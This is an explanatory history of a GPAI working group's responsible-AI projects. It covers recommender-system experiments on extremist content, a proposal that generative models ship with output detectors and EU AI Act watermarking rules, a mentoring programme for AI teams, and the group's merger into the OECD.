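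What the system recommends affects what the user does next, and the system learns from that too. Someone who watches one angry political video may get several more, watch some of them because they are there, and so appear to like such videos more than before. The project team worried that these small steps could lead people towards harmful material, including terrorist propaganda.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether this happens. If people who see a lot of extreme content also hold extreme views, the feed may have changed them, or they may have gone looking for the content. Researchers can create fake accounts and record what they are shown, but a fake account does not react as a person would. Studies from outside the companies had reached conflicting results, and the team blamed the studies' methods, none of which properly tested cause and effect.

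Social media companies routinely test the effects of their recommender systems by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what the groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in the groups' behaviour must come from the software or from luck. The companies normally measure engagement, such as time spent on the site. Knott and his colleagues proposed using the same experiments to measure changes in users' attitudes towards harmful content and in their behaviour around it.

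In a hypothetical experiment, 100,000 people get the usual feed and another 100,000 get a version that gives less weight to past clicks. Over three months, 300 people in the first group and 240 in the second start following accounts that promote violence. A gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so the usual feed is probably responsible for some of the difference.

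The team suggested starting with terrorist and violent extremist content. Governments and companies were already cooperating on it through the Christchurch Call, an agreement that followed the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand, and companies shared a database of known material. According to GPAI's annual report for 2021, the exercise would not affect users' experience, because it would add measurements to trials that a company was running anyway. Governments and the public would learn the algorithm's effects but not its design or users' personal data.

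This protects privacy, but the company would control the evidence, and outsiders would have to trust it to run the comparison properly and report the result even if it was embarrassing. Because the experiment would compare one version of a feed with another, it could not show how social media as a whole affects people. It could also easily miss a slow change over several years.

In a separate part of the project, the team considered who should decide what counts as harmful. It thought that each country's communities should decide, and that those who suffer most from online abuse should have the most say. The team tested a way of consulting such communities in New Zealand.

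### The search for a platform

New Zealand's government invited one company, which GPAI does not name, to take part in 2021. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes talks with several more companies the following year. The team complained that companies sent lawyers and policy staff to discuss a largely technical question, and asked to speak to engineers.

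In September 2022 the Christchurch Call announced a pilot scheme with the American and New Zealand governments, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit whose privacy software lets researchers run queries on a company's data without seeing the data. Elon Musk bought Twitter a month later, and the first trials went ahead with Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. The trials tested whether this kind of remote access worked. No platform appears to have run the experiment that GPAI had designed on extremist content.

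Experiments elsewhere suggest that the method is sound and that the results can be surprising. Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed for years. In 2021, its researchers, led by Ferenc Huszár, reported that the algorithmic feed amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of the seven countries they studied. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* an experiment they had run with Meta during the 2020 American election. People who spent three months on a chronological feed saw different content on Facebook and Instagram and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Neither study examined terrorist material, so GPAI's original question is still unanswered.

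The team's 2024 policy brief dealt with the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers demand data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. This puts researchers in a stronger position than if they had to wait for a platform to invite them, although the Act does not oblige platforms to run experiments that researchers design.

The team also began a study that did not need a platform's help. Social media companies use classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples, to find and remove harmful posts, but the public cannot see the examples. The team had people in India label political hate speech from two elections, to show that a group more open than the companies could create such a training set. The OECD lists a first report in December 2023 and an update in November 2024. The study concerns how platforms define hate speech and does not test whether recommender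 systems lead people to it.

### A detector for every generator

In 2023 the same team made the proposal that got the most attention. Knott, Pedreschi, Chatila, Bengio, Russell and seven others argued that a company should not be allowed to release a generative AI model unless it can show a reliable way of detecting the model's output. The detector would have to be a free-standing tool that anyone could use. A teacher could check an essay, or an editor a photograph, to find out whether that company's model had made all or part of it. GPAI published the proposal in July, and a version appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

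The argument is mostly about who should do the work. An outsider trying to recognise AI text can examine only the text, while the developer can prepare the output in advance. The developer also earns money from the model, so it seems fair for it to bear the cost.

The obvious objection was that detectors did not work. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the tool in July, the month GPAI published its proposal. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland also showed that, in theory, even the best detector can score no more than ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, where ½ is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here *d* measures how far AI text differs statistically from human text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). At *d* = 0.2 the limit is 0.68. As models write more like people, *d* shrinks and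 detection gets closer to guessing.

A developer can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to a model's text instead of relying on style to identify it. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. A person who does not know the key will use green words about half the time. The probability that at least 130 of that person's 200 words would be green is below one in 50,000.

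Paraphrasing defeats this fairly easily, because replacing the words removes the pattern. The developer can instead keep a record of everything its model has written and search it for a close match in meaning. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2023 and caught 80–97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. This method suits a service such as ChatGPT, where everything passes through the company's computers. But the company must store a vast number of private conversations, and a 1% error rate is troubling if a school checks thousands of honest essays.

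Neither method works well for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The developer has no record of what users generate, and a user with some skill can switch off most watermarks. Knott and his colleagues did not solve this problem. In a 2024 follow-up paper, they called for extra duties on open-source generators and conceded that detection was "by no means a panacea". A rule covering the most popular services would still catch a lot of casual deception, but determined propagandists would use other generators.

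### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now contains a similar duty. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including open-source systems, must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

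The OECD's page on the working group describes its 2023 social media work as "influential" in the development of the AI Act and in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, but gives no evidence. The timing of the group's proposal makes influence on the AI Act possible. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 required notices on chatbots and deepfakes but had no rule about machine-readable marks, and neither did the positions that the Council adopted in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The rule was added during the negotiations between the three institutions, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023.

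Others were making similar suggestions in the same months. In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content. The negotiations over the Act took place largely behind closed doors, and neither the Act nor its recitals mention GPAI's proposal. The proposal may have helped, particularly since some of its authors were very well known, but the public record does not show that it did.

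The Act also requires less than the group wanted. Article 50 does not explicitly require a public detection tool, and a company does not have to prove that its detector works before releasing a model. The Commission's voluntary draft code of practice, published in December 2025, came closer by asking companies to offer a free detector or a similar service.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act delayed the marking rule until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, so the rule now covers both old and new generators.

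## Mentoring AI teams, and the merger into the OECD, 2023–2026

Most of the working group's projects had produced advice for governments. In 2023 the group also began to advise the people who build AI systems, through a programme called Scaling Responsible AI Solutions. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Amir Banifatemi, a co-founder of the non-profit AI Commons, led the programme and soon became co-chairs of the working group.

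The programme's premise is that an AI system can behave responsibly in a pilot and still fail when it reaches new users, regions or uses. For example, Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well in tests, but Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that clinics in Thailand often had to photograph patients' eyes in poor light. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to judge. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong.

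*Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024) describes other problems that growth causes. A small bias does more harm as more people use the system, and developers can easily offer it in another country without knowing which laws apply there. Larger systems also need more people to label data and check results, and companies often give this work to low-paid workers in poorer countries.

### The 2023 cycle

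Twenty-three teams applied in the first year. The organisers chose seven, but two withdrew. The other five each had three sessions with expert mentors and wrote a "deep dive", a short document about their main responsibility problem and how they meant to deal with it. They then drew up a plan, which GPAI's experts were to evaluate before awarding a certificate.

One team mapped forests in the Mexican state of Jalisco with a model that was about 80% accurate. Such a map may show trends, but it isn't accurate enough to justify fining or prosecuting people. Suppose, for example, that the authorities check 10,000 plots, and owners have illegally cleared 200 of them. If the model is right 80% of the time about both cleared and untouched plots, it flags 160 of the cleared plots, but also 1,960 of the 9,800 untouched ones. Only about one in thirteen flagged plots has been illegally cleared. A flag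 might justify sending an inspector, but most visits would find no illegal clearing.

Trends are easier to measure because the authorities can correct for the errors across the whole region. If the true share of cleared plots is *p*, the model flags a share *f* = 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*f* − 0.2)/0.6. In the example, *f* is 0.212, which correctly gives a *p* of 2%. If clearing doubles the next year, *f* rises to 0.224 and the formula gives 4%.

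This works only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose nobody clears any more land, but a dry year makes healthy forest look different and the false alarm rate rises from 20% to 21%. The formula would then show clearing at 3.6%, almost double the true figure. So even a map that only shows trends needs regular checks on the ground, and new checks before it is used in a state with different forests.

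The second case is ergoCub, a project of the Italian Institute of Technology and Italy's workers' compensation authority. It develops robots and wearable sensors that could reduce workplace injuries from lifting and other physical strain. The project's mentors and developers disagreed about workers' objections to the sensors and about ethics review.

The disagreement matters because an employer could use the same measurements that protect a worker's back to see who works slowly or rests often. Asking workers for consent doesn't settle the matter. European data protection authorities have long held that employees can rarely consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An ethics committee can set conditions for a research trial, but it may have no authority once other companies buy the product. This is the kind of problem the programme was looking for, since it may be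 hard to notice in a pilot with volunteers.

ergoCub won an award at GPAI's New Delhi summit that December, according to Le Peuch (2024), in *2023 GPAI Summit*, a retrospective for CEIMIA. The award shows that GPAI thought well of the project. It doesn't show how the dispute ended or whether workers were better off.

### The 2024 cycle and the African track

The second cycle ran from June to November 2024 and gave each team six sessions instead of three. Howson counted 21 teams from eleven countries, but the list of teams includes only ten countries. Thirteen teams belonged to a new African track with its own mentors, paid for by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC).

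Interest grew only in Africa. Thirty-one teams applied for the African track, while the global track received eleven applications, fewer than half as many as in 2023. The global track accepted eight teams. Five were Polish, including two from the same company, Orange Innovation Poland.

One global case was Migam, a Polish company building an avatar that translates text into sign language. It trains its model on videos of people signing. Charities supplied some of the best videos, but often had no proper agreement with the people in them. Migam already had rules to protect its customers' data, and the mentors helped it also consider the people in its training data. Migam planned a "data clean room", where software would reduce each signer to a skeleton of joints and lines and even out differences in faces and bodies. It would then discard the original video and train the model on the processed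 version.

This is better than keeping the videos, but it may not make the signers anonymous. In 2021, Félix Bigand and colleagues recorded six users of French Sign Language with motion sensors and trained a simple program to tell them apart. The program worked just as well after the researchers removed differences in body size and shape. Processing the videos also doesn't make up for the missing consent. Howson's own recommendations say people should be able to consent to being in training data.

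Mentors could help only with what a team was able or willing to show them. AgentAnalytics.AI, an Indian company, had built a group of language models to monitor its other AI agents for fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The mentors couldn't evaluate how this system explained its decisions, because the company was seeking a patent on the method. They couldn't judge accountability either, because it depended on how customers would use the system, and the company hadn't defined all the uses. The work therefore narrowed to fairness and leaks of private information.

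Other teams' main obstacle to growth had little to do with AI. Researchers in New Delhi had designed inexpensive software that finds a risk factor for glaucoma in eye scans. The mentors were satisfied with its data and accuracy, but the software relies on scanners that are expensive and not portable. The team planned to let clinics share scans with distant experts, but this helps only where there is a scanner.

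In the African track, a team from two Zambian universities was developing a solar-powered system to detect wild animals near villages and prevent dangerous encounters. It used YOLOv5, a popular program for finding objects in images, which has to be trained on pictures of the animals it should recognise. The team found it hard to collect data that covered Zambia's full range of wildlife. A system trained in one district might miss a species that is common in another, and villagers who trusted it would then be in more danger than before. If false alarms were frequent, people would stop paying attention to the system.

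The system might also record people going about their lives, and some rural communities might not want it at all. The team reported learning about privacy policies, fairness and working with communities, and above all that it should deal with these from the start. It planned to refine the system and look for better ways to involve the villages, which are sensible steps but ones that come before scaling.

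### Lessons and recommendations

Howson found that teams usually understood privacy and accuracy but knew less about who should control data, whether a system suited local culture, and how it might affect jobs. They also tended to look for technical fixes, which can create new problems. For example, a team might reduce bias by collecting much more personal data, or add AI monitors so that fewer people need to check the results.

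The report makes 20 recommendations. Developers should consult the people affected before they design a system and again before they introduce it somewhere new. In each new place, they should test the system and assess its effects on society and the environment. They should plan early for the time, money and skills this takes. People who provide or label data should receive fair compensation. Governments should fund open training materials in local languages, create dedicated AI regulators, and consider compulsory training for developers.

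Most of these recommendations are reasonable, but following them would be expensive for the teams the programme wanted to help. Howson points out that small developers, particularly in Africa, already struggle to find money, data and computing power, while the market rewards companies that move fast. A large company can pay for a new assessment in every country much more easily than a group of students in Cameroon can. The report asks funders to cover costs as a project grows. Without that money, the other recommendations could make it harder for small teams to compete.

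### The evidence for mentoring

CEIMIA's *Scaling responsible artificial intelligence solutions* predicts that its recommendations "will become references" for scaling responsible AI internationally, but the published evidence is much too weak to support that prediction.

In 2023 the teams supplied the descriptions of their own systems. In 2024 teams wrote their deep dives with their mentors, and Howson, whom CEIMIA had hired, based the report on their work. Two of the fifteen African mentors also belonged to teams in the track, though they may not have mentored their own. Everyone who described the results had taken part in the programme or worked for its organisers.

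There was also no comparison group. The organisers chose teams partly for their commitment to responsible AI, so those teams might have improved anyway. For example, while the mentors were discussing leaks of private information, AgentAnalytics.AI's potential customers raised the same concern. The African track had more than twice as many applicants as places, so the organisers could have run a fairer test there by drawing lots among the suitable teams and comparing those selected with the rest a year later.

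The programme may also have been a weak test of its own premise. Teams were supposed to have reached at least the pilot stage, but several hadn't. A Nigerian team that wanted to detect leaf diseases planned to build its first model within the next year. A Cameroonian team was still looking for town halls that would provide real documents for its archive app. Early advice may have helped these teams a great deal, but their experience provides little evidence about what goes wrong when a working system is adopted more widely.

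A committee of GPAI experts was to check whether the 2024 teams carried out their plans. The OECD's archive of the working group's reports contains no such evaluation for either year. Le Peuch's retrospective on 2023 mentions ergoCub's award but no certificates. There seems to be no public account of whether any of the 26 teams that completed the program later reached more users, or did so more responsibly than they would have without the mentoring.

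### The merger with the OECD

GPAI changed while the second group of teams was at work. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting its secretariat was due to end in December 2023. According to GPAI's merger proposal (GPAI, 2024), members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement. The OECD (2024) announced the resulting "integrated partnership" at a meeting in New Delhi in early July 2024.

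The partnership kept GPAI's name but works under the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for budgets. A secretariat at the OECD manages both the experts and the meetings. In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI (2024) promised all members an equal part in decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The declaration also merged GPAI's expert groups with the OECD's network of AI experts.

The working group's last reports came out in November 2024, after the merger, but were produced under the old system. They carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and that they do not reflect the members' positions. This changed little in substance, because earlier reports had also expressed only the experts' views. More significantly, the working group no longer had its own yearly programme leading up to a summit. The OECD now archives the group's reports and describes its 2024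 projects as work under GPAI's "previous governance".

Those last reports also covered gender equality and diversity in AI, and how governments can tell the public which algorithms they use, with case studies from Chile, the EU and the UK. Another project, on community digital ecosystems, tried to adapt the methods of the pandemic models so that marginalised communities would gain more from the data they provide.

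### CEIMIA since 2024

CEIMIA kept an official but narrower role after the merger. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it is one of three national centres, along with Inria in France and NICT in Japan. The centres have representatives on GPAI's new council and run "GPAI Associated Projects", which complement the partnership's main policy work.

OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine such projects for 2026. They include guidance for governments on sharing data, a network of laboratories that study AI and work, a new project on datasets and models for more languages and cultures, and the mentoring programme. In 2025, the mentoring programme invited applications for a third global group of teams and mentors, and its activities were to continue in 2026. Of the projects that the working group had started, it has most clearly continued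 under the new arrangement.

Africa has also become more important to CEIMIA. Its 2024 white paper, *Responsibly Scaling AI in Africa*, sets out a five-year plan to mentor AI teams, help governments write national policies, train local experts and research new uses of AI. The paper warns that foreign donors often set priorities that don't match African needs. CEIMIA's own work in Africa has the same weakness, since CEIMIA is Canadian and IDRC, a Canadian public body, paid for both the white paper and the African track. CEIMIA intends to use African mentors and follow the African Union's AI strategy, which should reduce the problem.

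### Outside views of GPAI

Scholars of AI governance have mostly discussed GPAI as one of many overlapping bodies. In 2021 the political scientist Lewin Schmitt described a fragmented field that was beginning to gather around the OECD because of its expertise and its influence on international norms. The merger fits that description. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that governments should strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better, since rivalry between states makes an ambitious new institution unlikely to succeed. The merger was a modest step in that direction, joining two groups of experts who already shared a host.

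A more serious criticism is that GPAI leaves out much of the Global South. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including a GPAI declaration. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them, and most of these were in the Global South. GPAI responds that it wants new members from developing and emerging economies, but the merger raised membership from 29 to 44 by adding the remaining OECD countries, most of which are rich. None of the seven African countries with teams in the mentoring programme belonged to GPAI at the time.

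The money also came from a small group of contributors. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* shows that Britain promised C$5.4 million for projects on data, well over half of the outside contributions listed up to March 2024. CEIMIA presents these contributions as proof that it can make its own funds go further. It had put C$3.5 million into 28 projects, which had produced 50 reports, tools and other results, 34 of which it classed as practical. These figures measure how much the projects produced, but not whether the results were used or had any effect.

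GPAI's own records suggest that its experts and governments sometimes had different priorities. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group* (2023), the American members wanted the experts to depart from their planned activities and quickly analyse how generative AI would add to AI's problems. The experts' chair called the working groups and support centres together in January 2023 and proposed a public discussion. GPAI presents this as a sign that it could respond to events, but it credits the chair's direct relationship with one member government, and a body created to advise governments should not have needed that to find out what they wanted.

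Later that year, governments looked outside GPAI for a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Canada and France had originally modelled their idea for GPAI on the UN's climate panel, which reviews the research for governments. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched after its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, became the closest equivalent in AI. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it, and Bengio, the working group's first co-chair, led the writing.
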